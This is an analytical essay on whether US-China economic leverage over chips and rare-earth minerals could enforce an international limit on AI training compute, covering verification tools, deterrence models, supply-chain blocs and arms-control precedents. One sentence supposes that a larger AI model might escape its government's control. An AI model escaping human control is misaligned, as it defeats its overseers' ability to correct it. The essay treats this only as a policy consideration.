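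Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but they cannot pick out a room with a few dozen chips. If China hid 1% of its 1.12 million chips, it could build 350 clusters of 32 chips, each twice the size the draft allows. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit gets lower, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

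Checking what known chips are doing is a separate problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how ready they are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but on-chip meters that count operations and cryptographic proof of what a company trained still need research. For a deal between the United States and China, Ansari favours methods that require little trust, such as tracking chips' locations and controlling exports of chipmaking equipment.

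American leverage over chips would help inspectors count them. TSMC packages most frontier AI chips, and only three companies make the advanced memory those chips need, so inspectors could track new chips from a small number of factories. They would miss chips made entirely in China unless the Chinese government let them into factories there too. China's leverage over minerals would hardly help, because a processor contains almost none of them and inspectors couldn't learn anything about a company's training runs from its gallium purchases.

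Both kinds of leverage could serve as a penalty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chipmakers that exceed production quotas could lose access to lithography machines, rare earths or design software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the best chips to countries that had not complied with international safeguards. However, negotiators would still have to decide where to set the limit, and a threat to withhold goods would not by itself get inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

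### Economic mutual assured destruction

Natalucci and Rebucci apply the idea of nuclear deterrence to trade and call the result economic mutually assured destruction. They compare its predictions with those of an older view, in which the United States can pressure China but China has no serious way to retaliate.

| Subject | If only the United States has real leverage | If each can seriously hurt the other | What happened in 2025, on their reading |
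|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The United States escalates and China gives way | Both escalate and show that they can retaliate | China answered the tariffs and the Affiliates Rule |
| Outcome | Chinese retaliation stays symbolic | Both step back but keep their legal powers | Both suspended their newest rules and repealed none |
| Company statements | Executives discuss only American restrictions | Executives discuss both countries' restrictions | Chinese restrictions drew almost as much attention by the end of the year |

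The last prediction is based on their count of mentions in companies' earnings calls. Mentions of American technology restrictions dominated from 2019 until late 2024. Mentions of Chinese restrictions then rose quickly, and by the end of 2025 the gap had shrunk to less than ten percentage points.

Such a count measures worry rather than harm. The other two tests have a different weakness. Natalucci and Rebucci published in August 2026, when they already knew how the 2025 dispute had ended, and a single truce has many possible explanations. Trump's taste for deals and the fall in share prices could have produced the truce without any general balance of economic power.

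The American chip rule of November 2026 is a fairer test of mutual deterrence because it came after Natalucci and Rebucci had published. Washington tightened its controls, and by early December China had threatened countermeasures but had not visibly taken any. So far, this seems to fit the older view better than mutual deterrence. It's still early, though, and Natalucci and Rebucci expect flare-ups that end with both sides backing down.

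Even if they are right, their theory explains why the two countries don't cut off trade completely, but not why either would limit AI. They expect the two countries' rivalry to move into subsidies, technical standards and pressure on other countries. The blogger guywj makes a similar point about the Cold War in *The Long Peace That Isn’t*: nuclear deterrence still allowed smaller conventional wars. A training run slightly above an agreed limit might likewise be too small a violation for either government to risk a trade war over.

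### From threats to promises

In *Mutually Assured Disruption*, the political scientist Christensen (2023) argues that economic ties can deter acts much more serious than breaking a trade deal. He thinks they are a major reason no two East Asian states have fought a war since 1979. He admits this is hard to prove, since it means explaining why something did not happen.

His evidence on Russia is more specific. In 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to cripple China's ordinary chip factories, which still needed American equipment, if China helped arm Russia. As of 2023, public reports suggested that China had not sold Russia weapons in large numbers, although Xi had good reasons to want Russia to avoid defeat. The threat gave China a reason to hold back because it could avoid the punishment by not supplying the weapons.

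The American chip controls of 2022 came with no such condition, so Christensen calls them "brute force", a term from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat can change China's behaviour only if China believes that it will be punished for a breach and that it can avoid punishment by complying. If it expects to lose access to advanced chips anyway, it has no reason to accept a compute limit to keep that access.

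US chip controls have since become more flexible. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 exports to China case by case instead of presuming denial, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The United States could now make licences depend on how China develops AI. But chips are an awkward reward under a compute agreement, because each delivery adds to the computing power the agreement is meant to limit. Sending the chips only to monitored data centres would be safer. Washington could also offer goods that add no compute, such as the jet-engine parts it withheld in spring 2025.

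Schelling (1980) studied how agreements can work between enemies who distrust each other and have no court to enforce their promises. One ancient method was to exchange hostages. A ruler who left his son with a rival had a strong reason to keep his word, and the rival knew it. Schelling described the nuclear "balance of terror" as a huge modern version of this exchange, with each country's population as the hostage.

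Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business. Suppose a parts maker buys a machine that can make parts for only one carmaker. If the parts maker cheats the carmaker and loses the contract, the machine becomes nearly worthless, so the carmaker has some reason to trust the parts maker. A company can therefore make a promise more believable by accepting a risk of loss if it breaks the promise.

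American dependence on Chinese magnets resembles a hostage, but it grew out of ordinary trade. The United States never offered it as security for a promise, and is now paying MP Materials to end it. To exchange hostages deliberately, each country would have to leave some dependence in place. For instance, the United States might agree to keep buying most of its car magnets from China while China kept relying on American design software. Neither government has shown any interest in such an exchange. It would probably have to involve civilian goods, because the US military would be especially unwilling to depend on Chinese magnets.

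### How long does the dependence have to last?

A simple model shows how the length of the dependence affects a promise. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a government would gain 30 once by breaking a compute agreement. The other country would then cut off supplies, which would cost the cheater 10 a year from the following year until it no longer needed them. Governments care less about distant losses, so the model multiplies each loss by 0.9 for every year of delay. With n years of dependence left, the total loss is:

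L = 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ) = 90 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The promise holds if the expected loss is greater than 30.

| Years of dependence left | Loss if inspectors catch every breach | Expected loss if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.4 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 58.6 | 29.3 |
| 11 | 61.8 | 30.9 |
| No end | 90.0 | 45.0 |

If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the promise holds only if about eleven years of dependence remain. If they catch every breach, four years are enough. Better inspection can therefore make up for a shorter period of dependence, but even perfect inspection is not enough when only three years remain.

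Stockpiles would also delay the harm from a cutoff. The model assumes this harm comes within a year, but a leading processor factory could probably run for six months to two years on existing supplies. If stocks protected the cheater completely for two years, the promise would need eight years of dependence instead of four. Chips already in data centres would keep working during a cutoff, so a company could finish a forbidden training run before it had any effect.

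A known end date can undo the promise even earlier. Suppose both governments are in the same position and only the first to break away gets the gain of 30. Each has a reason to cheat once three years are left, so both expect the agreement to collapse by then, with cutoffs to follow. A government that cheats with four years left therefore loses only 9, from one extra year of cutoff. If it waits, its rival may cheat first and take the 30. So it does better by cheating with four years left, and both sides will expect the agreement to collapse then. The same reasoning applies at five years, then six, and so on back to the day they sign.

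Real governments are unlikely to reason that far ahead. They also don't know when the dependence will end, and this uncertainty can help the promise hold. If there is a 10% chance each year that the dependence ends, the expected loss is 42.6 and the promise holds. At 20%, the expected loss falls to 25.7 and the promise fails.

Leverage may also shrink well before it disappears. The Hoover Institution's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) describes how a country's power increases disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of something. The first few plants outside China could therefore reduce China's leverage by more than their small output suggests. If a cutoff caused a loss of 10 in the first year and a quarter less each year after that, the total loss would be 27.7. The promise would fail, even though some dependence would remain indefinitely.

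The largest uncertainty is the gain from cheating. If a government valued it at more than 90, no length of dependence would be enough to deter it. Deterrence also depends on which minerals China withholds. The US Geological Survey estimates that losing Chinese gallium and germanium for a year would cost $3.4 billion, which would hardly deter a government that expected AI to transform its economy or its armed forces. A large cut in neodymium supply might, because the estimated damage is far greater.

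### Would either side carry out the penalty?

In the model, a cutoff automatically follows a violation, but a government might not want to go through with it. Once an American company has trained a forbidden AI system, closing American car factories won't undo the training. A cutoff would also lose China sales, and China might prefer to negotiate a new limit. If the United States expected that, it would take the threat less seriously.

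Smaller penalties agreed in advance would be more credible. China might suspend some magnet licences for a month after a first offence, and for longer after later ones. The punishing country would lose less each time and could show that it would carry out its threats. However, small penalties deter only violations that bring small gains, and one successful training run might be worth a great deal.

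Cutoffs can also harm countries that have done nothing wrong. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, notes that China's controls reduced mineral supplies to most other countries as well as the United States. MOFCOM can treat countries differently when it issues licences, but companies in third countries can resell the minerals to American buyers. To punish the United States effectively, China might have to restrict sales to Germany or South Korea as well. China could not be sure whether those governments would blame Washington for cheating or Beijing for the shortage.

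Both countries also have other uses for this leverage. China's suspension of mineral controls is part of a truce over tariffs and the Affiliates Rule, and Christensen expects American economic sanctions if China attacks Taiwan. If the two governments signed a compute agreement and China then stopped magnet exports over new tariffs, the United States would already be suffering the penalty meant to keep it from cheating on AI, so it would have less to lose by cheating. To prevent this, negotiators would have to reserve certain goods as leverage for the AI agreement and promise not to restrict them in other disputes, but that promise would be hard to enforce.

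### Is limiting AI too much to ask?

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, applies the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic pressure to work. The target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, it must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept. Andrade argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of them, because China could retaliate, trade moved through other countries, and Chinese leaders were never going to accept permanent American dominance in advanced technology.

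Andrade is more hopeful about AI because only about two dozen organisations work at the frontier, most of them with close ties to the state. Governments can deal with a group that small much more easily than with tens of thousands of exporters. But Andrade proposes fairly modest measures, including an incident channel, common tests for dangerous abilities and a ban on AI that helps design weapons of mass destruction. A limit on training would require much more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that America would give up its lead in AI under their draft, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

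Governments might become more willing if they came to fear advanced AI itself. A government that thought a larger model might escape its control would gain less by secretly training one. If that reduced the assumed gain from 30 to 10, two years of dependence would be enough to make the government keep its promise. Economic leverage could then persuade a government already close to agreeing, but probably not one that sees AI as essential to its survival.

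The 2025 truces are a weak precedent for a compute agreement. In *Stubborn Interdependence*, Gardels takes that summer's trade in chips and rare earths as proof that neither country can do without the other, and quotes Bessent's explanation: "They had things we wanted, and we have things they wanted." Each side got something it could use immediately, and a factory manager would soon notice if the magnets stopped arriving. Under a compute limit, each government would give up something it wanted, and the other might not notice a breach for months.

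Joint leverage over other countries looks more promising. Scher and colleagues warn that if only the United States and China paused, the next closest country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. But if the two agreed, they could withhold both advanced chips and refined minerals from any country that refused to join. Few countries could replace both supplies, and most could do little to retaliate. The United States and China would first have to want the agreement themselves.

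### Could tracing metals show how to trace chips?

China's mineral licences already tie a material to its final user, and the suspended Notice 61 would have required sellers to give buyers a declaration of rare-earth content. A chip registry could similarly record each chip's maker, owner, location and declared purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving every high-performance chip an identifier at the factory and logging each later transfer.

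For the equipment and components used to make chips, they point to American rules on conflict minerals, which rely on company documents, outside audits and central registries to trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. Chips should be easier to trace than metals in one respect, because a chip remains a single object and can carry its own secret digital key, while a refinery can mix dysprosium from two mines so thoroughly that nobody can separate them again.

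With that key, a chip can also help to prove where it is. In a method Ansari describes, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. If a chip licensed for Malaysia replied that quickly to a server in Singapore, it could not be in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. An owner could disconnect a chip to avoid the test, but the missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit. The test would not show what the chip was being used for.

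Inspectors could also compare what goes into a factory with what comes out. If a chip plant processed 1,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, and 70% of the chips worked, it should have 42,000 working chips. If the registry showed only 38,000, the plant would have to account for the other 4,000. Inspectors could check a magnet factory in a similar way, by comparing the dysprosium it bought with the dysprosium in its products.

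Smuggling could undermine such a system. Traders have relabelled gallium as art supplies to get it past Chinese customs, and smugglers could mislabel chips too, which are small and valuable. A registry would also omit the processors that Huawei designs and has made in China, unless China reported them honestly or let inspectors count them.

Whoever ran the registry would learn a lot about both countries' industries. MOFCOM already gets detailed information about foreign supply chains from licence applications, and China would be very unlikely to accept an American agency collecting the same information about its AI companies. A joint body might be more acceptable. Ansari expects even stronger resistance to chips that a foreign authority can switch off remotely, because many countries would see these chips as giving the United States power over their infrastructure.

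The better tools will also take time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop checking mechanisms inside chips, and another four years to bring them into wide use. If work began now, that would happen between 2032 and 2034. By then, chipmakers and the American military may be able to get enough gallium and magnets elsewhere, so a Chinese export cutoff would be a weaker penalty just as inspectors got better evidence. An agreement made sooner would have to rely mainly on inspectors visiting data centres.

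Apoorba Banerjee's *US-China rare earth talks*, published by the Lowy Institute, suggests a possible starting point. It proposes having neutral auditors check the origin and content of magnets shipped to America's allies, fast-tracking licences for a list of rare-earth products for six to nine months, and publishing monthly figures on processing times and refusals. The proposal aims to make trade predictable and does not mention AI.

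The monthly figures would also be useful to a compute regime. If licences slowed after an alleged breach, everyone could see from the figures whether China was imposing a penalty, how severe it was and when it ended. Banerjee notes that global exports of Chinese magnets rose by 157% in June 2025 once officials approved more licences, so China can quickly reward a return to compliance.

The audits would give both governments some practice accepting an outsider's findings, at little risk. An auditor can test what is in a magnet without learning many secrets, though proving where the metal came from would still require tracing the paperwork. A data centre is much more sensitive, because an inspector might learn how a company trains its models or what work it does for the armed forces. Negotiators would have to settle what inspectors could see and whom they could tell, and Chinese companies would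 still need MOFCOM's permission to let them in.

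## Do the controls push the world into two supply blocs?

The controls have pushed China and the United States to build separate supplies of the chips and minerals they consider most sensitive, but have not split the rest of the two countries' trade. Even a partial split would matter for AI, because if China made all its own AI chips, an agreement on AI compute could no longer rely on foreign sales records, tracking features required by US law or the threat of a supply cutoff. It could still use satellites, inspections that both governments agreed to, and each government's authority over its own companies.

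### How defensive steps can separate two economies

The magnet and software cutoffs of spring 2025 showed the United States and China how badly each could hurt the other. Both governments then spent money to make a repeat less harmful. Washington backed MP Materials, and Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips and AI a central aim of its latest five-year plan. As these efforts succeed, each country has less to lose from a cutoff, so less trade remains to back an agreement on compute.

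*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the risk of losing foreign supplies helps deter China from invading Taiwan, because TSMC's factories would be useless without them. It also argues that American export controls weaken this deterrent by forcing China to replace those supplies in peacetime. Once China has done so, it would lose less by invading. A compute agreement would have the same weakness, because the threat of losing foreign chips would not deter cheating by a country that has already lost access to them.

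The world could split into two supply blocs even if neither government wants it to. Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. One state arms itself in case of attack. Its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. In supply chains, the protective step is building a refinery or chip factory.

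A simple game shows how two governments that both prefer trade can still give it up. Each outcome has an invented score for one government, which can either keep relying on its rival or pay to become independent.

| The government's choice | Score if the rival keeps relying on trade | Score if the rival becomes independent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep relying on the rival | 10 | 2 |
| Become independent | 8 | 5 |

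The best outcome is for both to keep trading. The worst is to depend on a rival that no longer needs anything in return. If p is the chance that the rival keeps relying on trade, the government should do the same when:

10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 5(1 − p), or p > 0.6

Even if two governments would both rather trade, one that sees a 70% chance that the other will keep trading does so too, while one that sees a 50% chance pays to develop its own supply. A new export control lowers the other side's estimate, and so does a new refinery, even if its owners built it only as insurance.

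Officials on both sides already describe each other's precautions as hostile. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Helberg leads Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, calls for "reducing excessive dependencies" and does not name China. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily nevertheless accused the group of "blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

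Pham and Scholten want to limit export controls to technology with direct military uses and give each control an end date or clear conditions for lifting it. In the game, that would make each side think the other is more likely to keep trading. They also want the United States to spread production among allies instead of bringing it all home. That would help less, because a TSMC factory in Arizona ties the United States to Taiwan and Europe but does nothing to keep the United States and China dependent on each other.

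### What have America's partners signed?

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. By the following summer it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists members as varied as Japan, the Netherlands, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Costa Rica. In November 2026 ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The ten do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies control two of the strongest chokepoints in chipmaking.

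The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has concentrated on minerals. *G7 Acts on Critical Minerals as China Tightens Grip* (Francis, 2026) reports that its leaders agreed in June to coordinate their stockpiles and set a 2030 target of a 60% cap on rare-earth supply. The cap presumably applies to the share from any one country. They also promised a joint response if anyone restricts their access to minerals, according to Law360's *G7 Leaders Pledge To Secure Critical Mineral Supply Chains*.

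| Grouping | Members | What they agreed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by summer 2026 | Shared aims on chips, minerals, energy and AI | No |
| G7 minerals pledge, June 2026 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US | Aligned stockpiles, a monitoring platform led by the IEA, a 60% cap by 2030 | Political pledge |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, UK, US | Five working groups on AI and supply chains | No |
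| Agreement on Trade in Critical Minerals | Undecided | A US proposal that could include price supports | Would be, if signed |

The minerals trade agreement that US Vice President JD Vance proposed in February 2026 would do the most to create a real bloc. Members would support prices for their own producers and use adjustable tariffs to stop cheaper imports from undercutting them. For example, if members set a price of $100 a kilogram for an oxide that Chinese refiners sold for $60, a $40 tariff would mean that a factory inside the bloc no longer saved money by buying from China.

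America's allies have been reluctant to join a US-led supply bloc. Reuters reported in June that G7 governments disagreed about who would pay the higher prices and how far down the supply chain the support should go (Payne and Scheyder (2026), *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry*). Washington wanted to set prices with a Pentagon AI program that estimates what a metal should cost without Chinese market manipulation. European officials worried that this would give the United States too much influence. France and Canada wanted the G7 to lead the bloc, while the United States preferred quick deals with one partner at a time. American officials hoped to offer Japan and the EU binding terms by the end of June, but in August a binding agreement was still under consideration, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Building the Coalition of a Plurilateral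 Trade Agreement* (2026).

Governments have signed many weaker deals. Cotula, Bulman and colleagues (2026), in *Critical minerals agreements*, count 114 between 2021 and 2026. More than 50 were signed in the 18 months before June 2026, though few of them "have teeth", according to Jamasmie (2026), in *Critical minerals diplomacy surges, but few deals have teeth*.

So far, countries have been able to join these groupings and keep trading with China, but membership can still provoke opposition at home. In November, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

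### One chipmaker under two legal systems

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese electronics company Wingtech, shows how a company can lose the ability to operate in both supply chains. It makes simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. It made most of its wafers in Europe but cut and packaged most of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China.

Wingtech was among the 140 organisations the United States put on its Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule, issued on 29 September 2025, therefore covered Nexperia too. The next day the Dutch government took power to block major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Court papers show that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace him to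 get an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Later that month the Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and a Honda factory in Mexico halted production for lack of chips. By late November 2025, after the Trump–Xi truce, China had allowed exports for civilian use again, the United States had suspended the Affiliates Rule and the Dutch government had suspended its order.

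Nexperia remained split. In September 2026 Wingtech sought 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) in damages from Nexperia and others for carrying out Dutch restrictions (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A Chinese court froze about $318 million in assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch maker of chip equipment (China Daily, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units in Amsterdam for $2 billion. Nexperia says they built a separate supply chain in China that disrupted its business and now competes with it, which Wingtech denies (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

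The courts have since issued conflicting orders. On 11 November an Amsterdam court told Wingtech and related parties to withdraw some of their claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Wingtech is also suing Nexperia's managers in China for obeying the Dutch measures.

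Nexperia is an unusual case. The Dutch court also had concerns about how Zhang ran the company, and few chipmakers have a Chinese owner and a European head office. But many companies make parts in one country and finish them in another. Nexperia could do this only while both governments allowed it, and its two halves continued to separate after the governments suspended their measures.

### Japan's partial return as a customer

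Japan belongs to Pax Silica and restricts exports of its own chipmaking equipment, but China's pressure on it in 2026 came from a separate dispute over Taiwan and security, which had worsened relations in 2025. When the four-month halt in gallium shipments ended in May, observers expected the new sales to be for civilian uses, according to Nurmamat. Nurmamat also reported that germanium exports to Japan were still on hold in June. Japan Today found in July that germanium exports to Japan had hardly changed, so the two reports may cover different germanium products.

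All of China's gallium exports in May went to Japan, a founding member of Pax Silica, the American supply grouping. China would hardly have allowed this if it were determined to separate the two supply chains. But its exports of heavy rare earths to Japan did not resume with the gallium. Japan can stay in both supply chains only for the materials and uses that China chooses. Joining Pax Silica did not protect Japan from the shortage, and staying out of American chip policy would not have protected it from a dispute about Taiwan.

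The Carnegie Endowment thinks third countries will determine how well both sets of controls work. The United States needs Japan and the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking machines from China, and China needs third countries not to pass its minerals on to American buyers. The cases of Nexperia and Japan suggest that neither power can count on much loyalty. Each can punish a third country or company for siding with the other, which gives third countries a reason to find suppliers that neither power controls.

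### What a compute regime would lose

Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips works because a few companies design, make and sell most of them. If Huawei designed a chip, a Chinese factory made it with Chinese machines, and a Chinese company installed it, no step would leave a foreign sales record.

Estimates of factory output would be a poor replacement. Suppose Chinese factories processed 100,000 wafers a year with 60 AI chips on each, or 6 million chips in total. China would gain 2.4 million usable chips if 40% of them worked and 3 million if 50% did. An outsider who did not know which percentage was right could miss 600,000 chips, over half of what Epoch now attributes to China as a whole.

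A separate supply would also escape tracking rules. Members of the US Congress proposed in 2025 that exported AI chips be able to report their location. The United States can require this of Nvidia, and it could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to claim the same power over many foreign chips. That claim is already hard to enforce inside China, and it would lose its legal basis once Chinese factories stopped using American technology.

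Competition could then weaken tracking elsewhere. A data-centre company in the Gulf that wants the best chips today has to accept Nvidia's terms and American licence conditions. If Huawei offered a good alternative without a location check, some customers would choose it for that reason, and Nvidia would press Washington to stop requiring the check. China and the United States would need to adopt the same tracking rule at the same time, or each would fear losing customers to the other.

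The threat of a cutoff would fade more gradually. China's foreign lithography machines need spare parts and servicing, so the Dutch and American governments could still slow its chip production after it stopped buying foreign processors. Once China and the United States had replaced what they now buy from each other, each would need another penalty for a broken promise.

### What would still work

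Satellites can spot a large data centre whoever made its chips. Separation might make some Chinese sites easier to see, because less efficient chips need more electricity and cooling to do the same work. But it would make their compute harder to estimate. Suppose two data centres each use 100 megawatts, and one has chips that do twice as many calculations per unit of electricity. They look alike from above, but one has twice the compute. Outsiders can look up the efficiency of Nvidia chips but would have to guess that of secret Chinese ones.

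Inspectors could settle the question if China let them in, and if China had signed a compute agreement, it could give MOFCOM's permission in advance. Inspectors can count and test a Huawei chip as easily as an Nvidia one. With Huawei chips, however, they would lack an independent sales record from which to estimate how many chips to expect, so they would find it harder to notice an undeclared site.

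Each government would also keep power over its own companies. Chinese officials have already influenced which Nvidia chips companies buy, and they could require every large data centre to register its chips and training runs. The United States could do the same, and the two governments could then exchange totals. This exchange would help if companies were the likely cheats, but it would do little if a government were hiding its own project.

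Tracking could improve within the American group while getting worse elsewhere. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that would compare customs declarations with shipping records and flag suspicious loads. Bean thinks it could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money.

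### How far has the separation gone?

Trade is still large, and China remains a huge buyer of chips and seller of magnets. But Pham and Scholten think total trade is a poor guide, and they care more about the few goods that nobody can replace. Russia sold a great deal of energy to Europe and still invaded Ukraine, partly because it could find other buyers. If the United States bought twice as many Chinese toys and no Chinese dysprosium, trade might grow while China lost most of its leverage.

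Dependence on those few goods is still strong. Pham and Scholten cite figures that China has about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States has 74%, although the Federal Reserve calls the data uncertain. Pham and Scholten think it very unlikely that any country could escape modern supply chains completely.

Both governments have also chosen to suspend their newest rules rather than enforce them. The suspensions have kept goods moving and show that neither side wants an immediate break, but they do less to discourage new factories. A refinery takes years to build and decades to pay off, so investors can't base their plans on a pause that expires in January. Chip buyers have the same problem, because Washington has repeatedly changed its policy on chip exports, as Pham and Scholten point out, and a Chinese company could not safely count on any one policy lasting.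 These reversals may be the worst approach for the United States, because they give China a strong reason to build its own chips while still letting it buy foreign ones in the meantime.

The best reason to doubt a full split is that most buyers only want a second supplier. If the G7 meets its target and the cap applies to single countries, China could still supply 60% of G7 members' rare earths in 2030. A carmaker that adds a second magnet supplier is safer, but it may keep buying mostly from China because it is cheaper, as Japanese companies have done.

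This is less reassuring for compute than for cars, because a few new plants could end chipmakers' dependence on Chinese minerals while ordinary trade continued. China has also tried harder to replace foreign suppliers in AI chips than in any other product. The two economies could therefore remain closely connected but lose most of the links that a compute regime could use.

### Did arms control need trade?

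The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States and the Soviet Union began the Cold War with separate economies and kept them separate. They traded a little, and the Soviet Union bought a lot of American grain from 1972, but neither could have crippled the other's industry by stopping exports. They still agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963, long-range missiles in 1972 and shorter-range missiles in 1987, so governments can reach arms agreements without trade to back them up.

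Those agreements had other support. Each country could destroy the other, so both had a strong reason to avoid an uncontrolled race, and they chose limits they could check. The 1972 missile agreement capped launchers because each side could count silos and submarines by satellite, and both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Large data centres are about as easy to find as silos, but unlike silos they have more than one use. The same data centre can answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next.

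A nuclear testing treaty is a closer comparison. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from the shock waves in the ground, but the same explosion makes stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had broken the limit. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty finally entered into force in 1990.

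Inspectors checking a limit on training compute could estimate computation from electricity use, but they would need to know how efficient Chinese chips are. Estimating the size of an underground nuclear test from its shock waves raises much the same problem, because the estimate depends on the surrounding rock. Calibration, the remedy used for nuclear tests, might work for chips too. Chinese engineers could run an agreed calculation on their chips while foreign inspectors measured the time and power it took. Inspectors could then make better estimates for other sites that used the same chips.

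The 1972 ban on biological weapons is the discouraging example, because it had no inspections and ordinary-looking laboratories could do the forbidden work. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Training runs inside a data centre are more like that laboratory work than like missile silos, so a compute agreement that relied on satellites alone could fail in the same way.

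Another difference is that missiles earned nothing, so limiting them saved both governments the cost of building more. AI companies expect to earn a great deal from larger models, and they would lobby against a limit in a way that missile customers never did.

One Cold War precedent suggests that separate chip supplies could even make an agreement on compute easier to reach. The United States accepted limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken it in the number of land-based launchers. American chips are now far ahead, so a cap on compute would require Washington to give up a lead. It would have less to give up if Chinese chips caught up, but inspectors would then have fewer ways to count China's chips.
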